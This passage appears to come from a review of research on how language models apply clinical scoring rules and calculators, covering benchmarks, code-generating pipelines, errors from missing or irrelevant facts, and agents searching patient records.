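Memory for formulas may matter less for newer models. Zhong and colleagues cite a score of 86.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a Python environment, about what the GLM models reached when given the rule. The benchmark also leaves few other ways to fail, since every question names the calculator and every note should contain the numbers the calculator needs.

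### A pipeline that writes its own calculators

A calculator does not help much if the model enters the wrong formula. In Krohn-Grimberghe's survey of published results, GPT-4 got 48.5% of the original MedCalc-Bench questions right with chain-of-thought prompting and code. Khandekar and colleagues had measured 37.9% with chain-of-thought prompting alone. Zhong and colleagues therefore combined a calculator with a search for the rule. Their system works in four steps:

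1. Retrieve the rule. The system searches medical calculator websites such as MDCalc. A language model turns the results into a fixed record of the inputs, units, formula, special cases and form of the answer.
2. Write and test the code. GPT-5.5 turns the record into a Python function. The system runs the function on eight randomly chosen training questions, using the annotated values, and returns any mismatch with the reference answers to GPT-5.5, which can revise the code up to four times.
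3. Extract the facts. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, reads the patient's note and fills in a form with one field for each input. It sees three completed examples for the same calculator. It enters "false" for a yes-or-no finding that is absent and leaves a missing number empty.
4. Execute. The Python function calculates the result from the completed form.

GPT-5.5 writes each function once. After that, only the small model and the finished code run for each new patient, which took 2.6 seconds per question on two graphics cards. A hospital could run both on its own computers and keep its notes in-house.

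Zhong and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on the 1,100 questions of MedCalc-Bench Verified with different kinds of help:

| Help given to Qwen3-8B | Final-answer accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 14.0% |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 31.6% |
| One worked example | 62.7% |
| Training on the benchmark's training questions, no code | 69.5% |
| Full pipeline without the form and examples | 79.2% |
| Full pipeline without training in extraction | 83.7% |
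| Full pipeline | 86.7% |

Removing the code lowered performance by 17 points, removing the form and examples lowered it by 8, and removing the training lowered it by 3. An untrained model with good code did far better than a trained model that had to produce the answer itself.

However, the code has to be correct. When GPT-5.5 wrote the functions from memory, without the search or the tests, they gave the right result for only 74.5% of questions, even with the annotated values as input. With the search and tests, this rose to 94.9%, and the accuracy of the whole pipeline rose from 73.3% to 86.7%. So even GPT-5.5 could not reliably reproduce all 55 rules from memory in the form the benchmark requires.

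It is unclear how much of that improvement is medical. The tests compare the code with the benchmark's reference answers, so some revisions may only have matched it to the benchmark's rounding or way of counting days. The experiment also added the search and the tests together, so it cannot show which helped more. The pipeline had access to solved examples for every calculator in the test. A hospital would have to prepare such examples for a new rule, and the pipeline's accuracy on a new rule is unknown.

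### Atorvastatin and hydrocortisone

The full pipeline got 146 questions wrong. Zhong and colleagues attribute 80 of these errors to extraction and 66 to the generated code, which failed even though every extracted value was correct. This split is approximate, because the same code failed on only 56 questions when given the annotated values. At least 10 of the 66 errors must therefore have another cause, such as a value that counted as correct but reached the code in an unexpected format.

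One extraction error concerns the HEART score of a 47-year-old man with chest pain. He gets 1 point for age, 2 for a troponin more than three times the limit, and none for his normal electrocardiogram or his only slightly suspicious history. The remaining points depend on his risk factors: one or two are worth 1 point, and three or more are worth 2. The note mentions diabetes, hypertension and atorvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The model did not infer high cholesterol from the drug, so it counted two risk factors:

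1 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 4.

The reference answer includes three, for a total of 5. Both totals are in the intermediate group, so this mistake would probably not change his care. If his troponin were only twice the limit, which scores 1 point in this version, the same omission would lower his total from 4 to 3, a score that emergency departments treat as safe for discharge.

The reference answer is debatable, because doctors also prescribe atorvastatin to people with diabetes and normal cholesterol to lower their risk of heart disease. A careful reader could therefore defend a total of 4.

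The code error has no such defence. The question asks how much dexamethasone, a strong steroid, is equivalent to 162.935 mg of hydrocortisone, a weaker one. By the usual conversion, 0.75 mg of dexamethasone equals 20 mg of hydrocortisone or 25 mg of cortisone, a different drug. The calculation should be

162.935 × 0.75 ÷ 20 = 6.11 mg.

The reference answer is 6.029 mg, apparently because the benchmark's script rounds the conversion factor, but 6.11 is well within the margin. The generated code instead calculated

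162.935 × 0.75 ÷ 25 = 4.89 mg.

The code searched the drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Because "hydrocortisone" contains "cortisone", the code treated the drug as cortisone and calculated a dose that was a fifth too low.

A language model that read the note would be unlikely to confuse the two drugs, but the code will make the same mistake for every patient whose hydrocortisone dose it converts. If one in five steroid questions involved converting from hydrocortisone, eight random tests would have a 17% chance (0.8⁸) of missing the error. A test for each drug on the list would have caught it.

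The 80 extraction errors amount to 7% of all questions, more than the 3 to 5 points that Krohn-Grimberghe attributed to reading. They occurred mostly in scores that require judgment about symptoms, timing or medical history, including the HEART score and the Charlson index. Exact arithmetic cannot correct these errors, though a larger model than Qwen3-8B might make fewer of them.

### Choosing among emergency rules

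In all the experiments so far, the model was told which calculator to use. To test whether models can choose one themselves, Wan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support*, took published cases in which doctors had used a score and cut the text off before the score appeared. The model had to pick the score from five options, including "none of the above". OpenAI's o1, the best model tested, got 66% of 100 questions right, while two medical trainees got 90% and 69%. The trainees' average of 79.5% is a weak human benchmark because their scores were so far apart. Some of the models' wrong choices were also reasonable alternatives. Among the best models, misreading the case caused about half of the errors, and not knowing the calculator caused only 7%.

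In *CDR-Agent*, Xiang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) built a system that both chooses and applies rules for injured patients in emergency departments. It has 15 rules, each written as a Python script. One of them, the NEXUS criteria, recommends a scan of the neck if the patient has any of five warning signs, such as tenderness over the spine or intoxication.

The system first converts the note and a description of each rule into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then selects the rules whose numbers are unusually close to the note's. GPT-4o then extracts the findings needed for each selected rule. The script checks that the rule applies to the patient (a rule for children does not apply to an adult) and works out the recommendation.

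Xiang and colleagues compared this system with GPT-4o alone, which got the note and all the rules in one prompt. They used 400 synthetic notes, written by GPT-4o from research data on injured children, and 144 notes collected from a hospital database, examination questions and another public set. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome for whom the rule recommends a scan, and specificity is the share of patients without the outcome for whom it does not recommend a scan.

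| Measure | Synthetic notes: GPT-4o alone | Synthetic notes: CDR-Agent | Collected notes: GPT-4o alone | Collected notes: CDR-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the right rules | 42.0% | 98.3% | 42.6% | 51.3% |
| Sensitivity | 81.8% | 98.3% | 93.6% | 68.3% |
| Specificity | 70.8% | 68.7% | 65.2% | 98.3% |

The synthetic notes were short, had no missing findings and needed one rule each. On the collected notes, where several rules or none might apply, the system chose exactly the right set only about half the time. On a measure that gives credit for partly correct choices, it did slightly worse than GPT-4o alone.

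Sensitivity fell because the system treats a missing finding as absent. If a note does not mention neck tenderness or any other NEXUS sign, the script classifies the patient as not needing a scan. For the collected notes, the outcome was whether the patient had received a scan, as GPT-4o inferred from the note. Doctors sometimes order scans that a rule would not require, so Xiang and colleagues point out that the low sensitivity on these notes does not show that the system missed injuries. Still, as with the PERC rule, treating missing findings as absent can let a patient go untested. The researchers suggest that clinicians could supply the missing findings in practice, but did not test this.

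### When a patient needs several calculators

Earlier calculator agents, systems that let a model choose and call tools, mostly looked for one rule at a time. *AgentMD* (2024) describes a system that finds the ten calculators closest to a patient's note, lets a language model choose among them and runs the chosen ones in Python. *MeNTi* (2024) adds a step that rewrites the request before the search. Wan and colleagues also cite Goodell and colleagues, who found that general tools and purpose-built calculators both improve models' medical calculations.

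*MedCalc-Pro* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests cases that need several calculators, where the request doesn't name them but describes a goal, such as assessing a patient's risk of stroke and bleeding. With the open model gpt-oss-120b, a method by Wang and colleagues that looks up the formula and runs code got 75.4% of results right when the question named a single calculator. Its accuracy fell to 13.7% when the case needed several unnamed calculators, because the search no longer found the right formulas. The accuracy of an agent that Zhao, Hou and colleagues designed for such requests fell less, from 80.2% to 59.5%.

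Finding or choosing the calculator accounted for 7 of 936 errors when the task named a single calculator, but 883 of 1,120 when cases involved several unnamed ones. The researchers describe checking only 50 cases by hand, so the rest were presumably classified automatically.

These figures probably exaggerate how badly the models chose calculators. Most of the cases with several calculators came from grouping questions about the same patient in MedCalc-Bench, an older benchmark. A calculator could therefore count as required just because MedCalc-Bench included a question about it, even if a doctor would have chosen another.

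Some calculations also depend on one another, as when APACHE II uses the patient's GCS. On 62 such cases, the new agent got 75.8% of the final scores right. Before calculating, the agent checks that each value is present and has the right type and unit, then compares the value with the note. Without these checks, accuracy fell to 64.5%.

### Tools that models leave unused

*MedMCP-Calc* comes closer to a doctor's request at work. Its 118 tasks describe a clinical situation in everyday language, and the model has to plan the calculations and query a patient database. It can also search the web and run Python. The results for two leading models from 2025 and for CalcMate, a model that the researchers trained for these tasks, were:

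| Model | Expected calculators chosen | Required data found | Correct results | Python calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.7% | 71.1% | 33.9% | 3.93 |
| GPT-5 | 59.8% | 53.1% | 26.7% | 0.06 |
| CalcMate-30B | 65.7% | 75.3% | 20.1% | 8.21 |

GPT-5 ran Python about once every 17 tasks and searched the web about once every four. The researchers see this avoidance of tools as a major weakness. But it cannot explain most of GPT-5's failures, because CalcMate used Python constantly and still got fewer results right.

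One task shows what else goes wrong. A 58-year-old man in intensive care has pneumonia in both lungs and too little oxygen in his blood. The doctor's request calls for ten calculations, and GPT-5 got two right. It left out four completely. Another needed only the patient's oxygen saturation divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air he was breathing:

91 ÷ 0.80 = 113.8.

GPT-5's output listed the saturation as not found, although it was in the database. To calculate the depth of the breathing tube, the model chose a calculator for tidal volume, the amount of air in each breath. The expected answer was 22 cm. A tube at the wrong depth can injure the vocal cords or send air into only one lung.

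The selection scores should be read with some caution because a doctor might reasonably follow a different plan from the expected sequence of calculators, which GPT-5 drafted for each task and people reviewed. GPT-5 also chose an average of 3.3 calculators per task that were not in the expected sequence, and some of these may have been sensible. However, the missing saturation and the wrong calculator for the tube are errors under any plan.

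### Training on calculation

Training can teach a model both the rules and the habit of using tools. CalcMate learned from about 1,000 example tasks that showed how to plan, look up the rule, query the database and run code. In the version with 4 billion parameters, the share of expected calculators it chose rose from 20% to 57% and the share of data it found rose from 9% to 71%, but the share of correct results rose only from 3% to 15%.

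MedCalc-R1, which got the 74% score cited in the previous section, combines training on worked solutions with reinforcement learning. According to Krohn-Grimberghe's survey, that score came from a version built on the large model DeepSeek-R1, and a version with 3 billion parameters got 51%. Open-book prompting scored higher without any training, but it was tested on MedCalc-Bench Verified, while MedCalc-R1 was tested on the original questions, many of which have wrong reference answers. The scores therefore do not show that supplying the rule text works better than training.

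Supplying the rule as text has a practical advantage, because a hospital can replace a paragraph when a formula changes. Zhong and colleagues note that a model that has learned the formula may need to be retrained.

### When step-by-step reasoning hurts

Chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled Qwen3-8B's score on MedCalc-Bench, but it seems to lower scores on most other clinical text. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, using clinical notes, case reports and online consultations. Chain of thought improved only 11 models, and only slightly, while five worked examples improved 91. DeepSeek-R1 scored 44.2 out of 100 with a plain prompt, 42.1 with chain of thought and 51.4 with examples. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025), which covers the same number of models and tasks, reports that 86.3% of models consistently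 did worse with chain of thought.

The type of task probably explains much of the difference. A calculation has intermediate results that a model needs to write down. Many of the tasks in *BRIDGE* require only a label, a billing code or a list of the diseases in a note, and a long explanation gives the model more chances to replace a correct first interpretation with a wrong one.

*When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) tested Google's MedGemma on 4,183 medical questions. Chain of thought turned 750 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected 512 wrong answers, lowering accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. In a question about a patient with organophosphate (pesticide) poisoning, the model correctly identified the poisoning and atropine as the antidote, but then kept reasoning and chose neostigmine, which would make the patient worse.

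Wu and colleagues found that models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1, were among the best on their tasks. But such models can also reason instead of looking up the data they need. In *MedMCP-Calc*, turning on Qwen3-235B's thinking mode raised its correct results slightly, from 7.4% to 7.9%, but cut the share of required data it found from 38% to 31%.

The effect on abstention varies too. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) reports that thinking mode made Qwen models slightly more accurate and slightly less likely to abstain. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), the prompt required the model to quote the relevant entries in a patient's record before answering. Accuracy was only 19.3% on 301 questions, but the errors shifted from invented answers towards omissions, which a clinician can more easily notice and follow up. Having to quote the evidence may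 matter more for abstention than the length of the reasoning.

### Which failures remain

No single kind of help covers all five steps from note to result, and each can introduce errors of its own:

| Help | Failures it reduces | Failures it leaves | Failures it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the rule | Forgotten formulas, wrong versions | Misread notes, arithmetic errors | Mistakes copied from a faulty rule text |
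| Calculator or code | Arithmetic errors | Misread notes, wrong choice of rule | The same bug for every affected patient |
| Agent that chooses the rule | Dependence on the user to name it | Missed calculators when several apply | Unneeded calculators |
| Training on similar tasks | Forgotten rules, poor use of tools | Many wrong final results | Outdated rules or faulty reference answers learned as correct |
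| Chain-of-thought prompt | Skipped steps in a calculation | Wrong formulas from memory | Correct first readings abandoned |

For a hospital that uses a few fixed scores, the strongest setup in these experiments combines a verified rule, code with a test for every branch, and a model that only fills in the form. Most of the remaining risk is in the form. A "false" in a field can mean either that a doctor looked for a sign and did not find it or that nobody wrote anything down, and the code treats both the same way.

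## Experiments that change the information in the note

When the code treats "not recorded" as "absent", the result is wrong only if the missing fact could have changed it. To test whether models detect when a missing fact could change the result, researchers delete facts from a case and ask the same question again. They also submit the same case twice, or make changes that should not affect the answer, such as putting the laboratory results before the physical examination or adding the patient's eye colour. A benchmark that includes each question only once, in one wording, can't show whether a model's answer would change in any of these tests.

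### When a missing fact matters

Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, tested whether models can tell when an incomplete description is still enough to apply a rule. Suppose a patient meets a criterion with a total of at least T points. Let S_min be the total if every missing item gives as few points as possible, and S_max the total if every missing item gives as many as possible. Then there are three cases:

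- If S_min ≥ T, the patient meets the criterion, whatever the missing facts are.
- If S_max < T, the patient does not meet it, whatever the missing facts are.
- If S_min < T ≤ S_max, the description does not settle the question.

One of the rules is the CHADS₂ score, which estimates the risk of stroke in atrial fibrillation. It gives 1 point each for heart failure, hypertension, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and 2 points for an earlier stroke or a transient blockage. A total of 2 or more means high risk. Watanabe and colleagues print three descriptions of a 65-year-old man:

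| What the description gives | Possible totals | Is he at high risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension and an earlier stroke, no diabetes or heart failure | 3 | Yes |
| An earlier stroke, nothing about the other conditions | 2 to 5 | Yes |
| No medical history | 0 to 5 | Unable to determine |

(The paper gives the second range as 3 to 5, but the total is 2 if he has none of the other conditions. The answer is the same.)

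Deleting the other conditions doesn't change the correct answer, because the stroke alone reaches the threshold, but deleting the stroke as well does. A note can also rule a patient out even when it is incomplete. If the man had never had a stroke, heart failure or diabetes, and only his history of hypertension was missing, his total could be at most 1, which is below the threshold.

A physician wrote 94 such cases for 16 scores. Of these, 32 were complete, 30 were incomplete but sufficient, and 32 were insufficient. The models had to answer "Met", "Not met" or "Unable to determine". Before the test, each model had to explain every score, and the researchers used only the scores it explained correctly, which were 88% of them on average, so a model not knowing the rules can't explain many of the mistakes.

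### Definite answers from insufficient descriptions

Watanabe and colleagues tried three prompts on eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. One prompt asked only for the answer and another added chain of thought. The third also contained a warning that the user would go to prison for any mistakes, and told the model to choose "Unable to determine" if it was unsure. Adding up the eight models' answers gives these percentages correct:

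| Description | Answer only | Chain of thought | Chain of thought and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Incomplete but sufficient | 89 | 90 | 86 |
| Insufficient | 44 | 55 | 64 |

The models applied the rules almost perfectly to complete cases, but gave a definite answer in about half of the cases that lacked the necessary information. GPT-5.2 recognised that information was missing in only 3 of 28 such cases when it gave just an answer, and in 16 when it used chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.5 did best among the newest models, scoring 77% with the warning.

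The warning made some models too cautious. The score of Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, rose from 73% to 86% on the insufficient cases but fell from 81% to 62% on the sufficient ones. Watanabe and colleagues found a similar trade-off across all models and prompts. They conclude that the prompts change how often a model abstains more than how well it distinguishes insufficient cases from sufficient ones.

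High scores on the sufficient cases are also weaker evidence than they look, because any guess about the missing facts leads to the correct answer by definition. Gemini 3 Pro got all of these cases right with every prompt, but a model that treated every missing finding as absent, without considering the alternatives, would also get them all right.

One of Gemini 3 Pro's mistakes shows this kind of guessing. A 46-year-old man has acute pancreatitis. The Glasgow-Imrie score gives a point for each of eight findings, and 3 or more points mean severe disease. His age, white blood cells, glucose and blood oxygen earn no points, but the description omits his calcium, urea, albumin and the enzyme LDH, so his total could be anything from 0 to 4. Gemini listed the four missing values and worked out that at least three would have to be abnormal to reach 3 points. It then inferred from his other results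 that the disease was not severe, and answered "Not met". The guess may well be right, but a doctor who accepts it has less reason to order the missing tests.

GPT-5.2 made the opposite mistake with the Apgar score, which rates a newborn's condition from 0 to 10 based on five signs. It answered "Unable to determine" because muscle tone was missing. The other four signs already added up to 7, which counts as normal, and muscle tone could only raise the total.

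With chain of thought, 125 of the 666 answers were wrong. The physician who reviewed them attributed 102 to filling in missing facts with plausible values and 18 to treating the lack of information as decisive.

Asking the models to check their own answers did not help. Under the chain-of-thought prompt, Gemini 3 Pro approved 29 of its 30 answers to insufficient cases, although only 15 were correct.

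Some of the over-commitment may come from treating an unmentioned disease as absent, a convention that MedCalc-Bench also follows. Under this convention, the man with no medical history has a CHADS₂ score of 0, and "Not met" is correct. A model that learned from such reference answers would do badly on ClinDet-Bench. Watanabe and colleagues assumed that clinicians would get every case right, but did not test any clinicians. The convention does less to justify over-commitment when laboratory values are missing, because leaving out a calcium result does not imply that it was normal.

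A program could do the range check exactly. If the form had a third value for "not recorded", the code could calculate S_min and S_max and abstain whenever they fell on different sides of the threshold. The model would still have to fill in the form correctly, but the code would determine whether the missing facts matter. Watanabe and colleagues tested only prompts, so how well this would work is unknown.

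The newest models in the test date from late 2025, so the results don't show whether later ones do better. The test is also small, with each model answering between 22 and 32 insufficient cases per prompt. At that size, a score of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about one third to two thirds.

### Examination questions with facts removed

*Knowing When to Abstain* applies a similar idea to medical exam questions in a benchmark called MedAbstain. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to remove details that seemed necessary for the answer, and gave models each question with and without an option to abstain. Adding the option affected the models' uncertainty and abstention much more than removing the details did. Worked examples and chain of thought made little difference.

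Reviewers of a sample of the shortened questions judged that a model should abstain on 78% of them. The model whose answers they checked abstained on only 13% of those, and 71% of all its abstentions were correct. These percentages would fit a sample of only 49 questions, with abstention appropriate on 38 and the model abstaining on 7, 5 of them correctly.

In the other 22% of the sample, abstaining was still inappropriate after the deletion. A test that required abstention whenever a fact was missing would penalise correct answers to those questions. ClinDet-Bench avoids this problem by using the possible range of the score to determine the reference answer. An examination question has no such range, so someone has to judge whether the remaining information is enough to answer it.

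### The same facts in a different order

Reordering a note should not change the answer as long as the dates and values stay the same. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the records of 2,400 real patients from an American hospital. The patients had come to the emergency department with abdominal pain and had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). The task was to name the disease, so the experiment tested diagnosis rather than the application of a fixed rule.

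The rules for using the data did not allow the researchers to send it to OpenAI or Google. They therefore tested models based on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on their own computers. Each case began with the history of the illness, followed by the physical examination, laboratory results and imaging reports. The researchers put those three parts in all six possible orders. The main results, in percent or percentage points, were:

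| Measure | Llama 2 Chat | OASST | WizardLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses with all information | 58.8 | 67.8 | 65.1 |
| Gap between best and worst order, average of the four diseases | 8.4 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Largest gap for a single disease | 18.0 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| Low laboratory results recognised as low | 26.5 | 70.2 | 45.8 |
| High laboratory results recognised as high | 50.1 | 77.2 | 24.1 |

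Comparing the best of six orders with the worst exaggerates small differences, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 18 points. The best order also differed between diseases, so a doctor who wanted to use it would need a rough idea of the diagnosis before asking the model.

Small changes in the wording of the question also affected accuracy. Asking for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" raised Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on diverticulitis by 7.0 points but lowered WizardLM's accuracy on cholecystitis by 10.6 points.

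Extra information often made the models worse. With only the history and laboratory results, Llama 2 Chat diagnosed pancreatitis 21.6 percentage points more often than with the full case. The models could read so little text that the researchers had to summarise long cases automatically, which may have contributed to the problem. Removing all normal laboratory results generally improved the models' diagnoses.

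Of the tests in the table, the one on laboratory values is the closest to applying a clinical rule. Each prompt gave a value with its normal range, and the model had to say whether the value was below, within or above the range. On high values, WizardLM did worse than random guessing, which would get a third right. A model that fails at this can't reliably assign points for a high white cell count or a low blood pressure.

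Hager and colleagues also compared the models' decisions with medical guidelines. When the models had to request information themselves, OASST asked for pancreatic enzymes, a standard test for pancreatitis, in only 56.5% of patients with the disease. All three models almost always recommended removing the appendix when they correctly diagnosed appendicitis in a patient who had had the operation. However, they recommended antibiotics for at most about a quarter of patients with appendicitis.

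### Newer models on the abdominal cases

Models have become much better at diagnosing these cases since then. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) gives results for a "full-information" test that appears, from its name and margins of error, to use the same 2,400 patients. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash got 88.7% right and Alibaba's open model Qwen 3.6 35B got 90.4%. A 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 got 82.0%, well above the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. Four doctors in the original study averaged 89%, but on a subset of 80 patients.

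The full-information test is fairly easy, because a radiologist has often already found the answer. Hager and colleagues found that 791 of 957 imaging reports on patients with appendicitis directly described the appendix as dilated, enlarged or filled with fluid. *MedGuideX* (2026) also uses this kind of test. One sample item includes a scan with a dilated appendix and inflamed fat around it, and the expected answer is acute appendicitis.

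Whether the order of the information still affects models from 2026 is an open question, because a high average score does not rule it out. Models probably no longer fail to compare a value with a limit. The complete cases in ClinDet-Bench require many such comparisons, and models from 2025 got nearly all of them right. It is less clear whether newer models follow treatment guidelines better. Recent models scored low on recommendations in Med Evidence Bench, but that test also required specific content that a short response could leave out.

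### Irrelevant details and translation

In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) had four models estimate the risk of hospitalisation for 50 artificial psychiatric patients. Each patient had 15 relevant features, such as diagnosis, sleep and alcohol use. The researchers added up to 50 features that should not affect the estimate, five at a time, including eye colour, recycling habits and whether the patient likes chocolate. They tested 11 versions of each patient on each model, using four prompts and five repetitions, which produced 44,000 responses in total.

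The researchers measured how much a patient's average score changed, in either direction, when the extra facts were added. This change grew with the number of irrelevant facts under all four prompts for GPT-4o mini and under three for Llama 3.3. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, was clearly affected under the neutral prompt. The researchers also report an effect on Claude under a prompt that asked for expert clinical judgment, but its p-value of 0.012 is above the threshold of about 0.004 they had set to account for multiple tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no significant effect under most prompts. The paper's abstract describes the increase as significant for all models and prompts, which goes further than these results.

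At least one model from 2026 is therefore still sensitive to irrelevant facts. The experiment can't show whether the scores became less accurate, because no fixed rule defines the correct risk. The HEART score, by contrast, gives no points for eye colour, and code that adds up its five elements would ignore it. Irrelevant text could still cause mistakes when the model extracts the facts.

Translating the notes seems to do less harm. Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, gave 11 models the same 30 invented outpatient notes in Portuguese and English. The models had to estimate the ten-year risk of a first cardiovascular event with SCORE2, a European equation, and assign one of three risk categories. The correct category was the same in both languages, and the models' performance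 was broadly consistent.

The mistakes that remained were mostly in the calculation. The models extracted the usual risk factors almost perfectly, but the prompt did not include the equation or the thresholds. Agreement with a panel of cardiologists, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.69 for the best model, GPT-4o. For the 20 patients to whom SCORE2 applied, agreement rose to between 0.85 and 0.90 for all models when the researchers put each model's extracted values into a spreadsheet with the correct equation. Eight clinicians who classified the same notes averaged 0.52.

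### The same patient, scored five times

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Heston and Lewis (2024), in *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain*, submitted sets of 10,000 simulated patients to ChatGPT-4 in five separate sessions. One set contained the five elements of the HEART score. Another contained the seven yes-or-no items of the TIMI risk score, which also estimates risk in chest pain and gives 1 point per item. (It is unrelated to the TIMI grade of blood flow in an earlier section.)

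The researchers asked ChatGPT-4 for a risk score without supplying the points, and it used different weights in each of five sessions. On a seven-point scale, recent aspirin use was worth between −0.35 and 0.70 points, compared with 1 point in TIMI. A patient with repeated severe chest pain, changes on the electrocardiogram and a positive blood marker has a TIMI score of 3. With the weights from the five sessions, the same patient would score 3.50, 2.45, 2.45, 4.20 and 2.10.

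ChatGPT-4's score differed from TIMI in 45% of cases and from HEART in 48%. These figures measure disagreement with the official scores, not inconsistency between sessions, since a model that used the same wrong weights every time would still disagree with TIMI. The disagreement could affect care, because 581 (24%) of the 2,405 patients whom ChatGPT-4 classed as low risk had a moderate or high HEART score.

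A third set had 44 facts from the history and examination and no official score to compare with. The five sessions disagreed much more on this set. At least three agreed on the general type of diagnosis, such as cardiovascular or pulmonary, for 56% of patients, and all five agreed for only 5%.

Models may do better when they have to apply a known rule instead of inventing one. *Large Language Models in Cardiology*, a review, cites a study by Safranek and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4 gave the correct HEART risk group in 100% of runs, compared with 81.5% for ChatGPT-3.5.

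ChatGPT-4 was sometimes unreliable even when the prompt named an explicit rule. *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage* describes a test with START, a short procedure for sorting disaster victims by urgency. ChatGPT-4 was right 63.9% of the time. Repeating the same prompt for the same patient accounted for 14% of the total variation in its answers, and changing the prompt accounted for 4.2%. Ideally, all the variation would come from differences between patients.

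Even an accurate model can give conflicting answers fairly often. If it makes a yes-or-no decision correctly with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that two runs disagree is

2 × p × (1 − p).

At 90% accuracy, 18% of patients would get a different answer if a second doctor submitted the same note.

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) found a large spread in a more open task. The system reviewed each patient's medication ten times, and a second language model scored the reviews. Only 27 of 190 patients got highly consistent results, with a standard deviation below 0.1. The scoring model's own variation had an average standard deviation of 0.041, compared with 0.192 for the system, so most of the spread came from the reviews.

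Most of the evidence on reruns comes from models from 2025 or earlier, and the studies of fixed scores used ChatGPT versions from 2024 or before. This evidence does not show how much the newest models vary on the HEART score or similar rules. If code does the calculation, only differences in the extracted facts could change the result.

### Information revealed in stages

Facts about a hospital patient arrive over hours or days, and a model's answer should change when an important one comes in. HealthDay (2026) describes a study by Rao and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open* that tested how well models handle this in diagnosis. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, the researchers took 21 models through 29 standard cases in stages during 2025, and medical students scored the answers at each stage. Mass General Brigham, the hospital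 group that led the study, reports that all the models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information. They did much worse earlier, when they had to list the possible diagnoses.

*ER-Reason* (2025) uses real emergency department records for a similar purpose, with 25,174 notes from 3,437 patients. Its tasks follow the patient from arrival through treatment choice and the decision to admit or discharge to the final diagnosis. A score on this benchmark may cover only some of these tasks. *MedGuideX*, for example, uses only the final diagnosis task, on 1,000 records, and gives the model all the notes at once, so its result does not measure how answers change as the model receives more information.

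Both studies test clinical judgment more than fixed rules. For a rule, the range of possible scores determines the correct answer at every stage. If the 65-year-old man's earlier stroke became known an hour after he arrived, the CHADS₂ answer should then change from "Unable to determine" to "Met" and stay there, whatever was later found about his blood pressure or diabetes.

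## Agents that must search the whole patient record

In most of the experiments so far, the prompt already contained the relevant text. On a ward, a stroke that changes a patient's CHADS₂ score may be recorded in one line of a six-year-old discharge summary. Researchers who test models on full records therefore give the models search tools and let them choose what to look for and when to stop. An agent can apply the rule correctly to the text it finds and still give the wrong answer because it never opened the right document.

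The records in these tests are long. In *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025), the average patient has about 9,000 entries, which come to about 3 million tokens in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging hospital data, but four out of five questions need at most two of the entries. *MedCache* (2026) describes a test on 91 patients chosen for their long histories, who averaged 12.7 admissions over 5.8 years and 2,125 laboratory results. For 63 of the 508 questions in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026), the earliest evidence is more than 180,000 tokens back.

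### The same question with and without the search

Xiang, Bao and colleagues (*ObGynLongBench*, 2026) measured how much accuracy models lose when they must find the relevant facts in a patient's record themselves. They wrote 1,500 multiple-choice questions about decisions in 976 pregnancies at one Chinese hospital. Each of 17 models answered the questions once from the relevant facts alone and once from everything recorded up to the day of the decision, which averaged 30,800 tokens. Every model was less accurate with the full history, by 7.6 to 22.7 percentage points. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, fell from 79.1% to 68.7%.

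Not all of that loss comes from reading, because a short list of relevant facts also hints at which rule applies. The researchers then tried other ways of giving three Qwen3.5 models access to the same history:

| What the model gets | Average accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts only | 75.1% | – |
| Whole history in the prompt | 59.6% | 30,951 |
| Passages from one automatic search | 58.9% | 4,308 |
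| Summaries updated week by week | 57.9% | 61,968 |
| Search tools, used as often as it likes | 64.2% | 35,786 |

The agent recovered 4.6 of the 15.5 points lost. The models are small and ran with their reasoning mode turned off, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the scores.

### When a search finds nothing

One question in *FHIR-AgentBench* is how many times a patient had "ostomy (output)" after a certain date. An ostomy is a surgical opening that drains into a bag, and nurses measure the output. The correct answer is 68, but the agent answered 0 because it searched the patient's procedures and the hospital had stored the measurements as observations. In another case, the agent looked for a patient's breathing rate under an international code, but the hospital used its own code, so the agent reported that there was no measurement that day.

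For about 24% of the questions, the correct answer is an empty result, so an agent can't treat every empty search as a mistake. In the previous sections, a missing finding could mean that the patient didn't have it or that nobody wrote it down. When an agent has to search the record, it can also mean that the agent looked in the wrong place.

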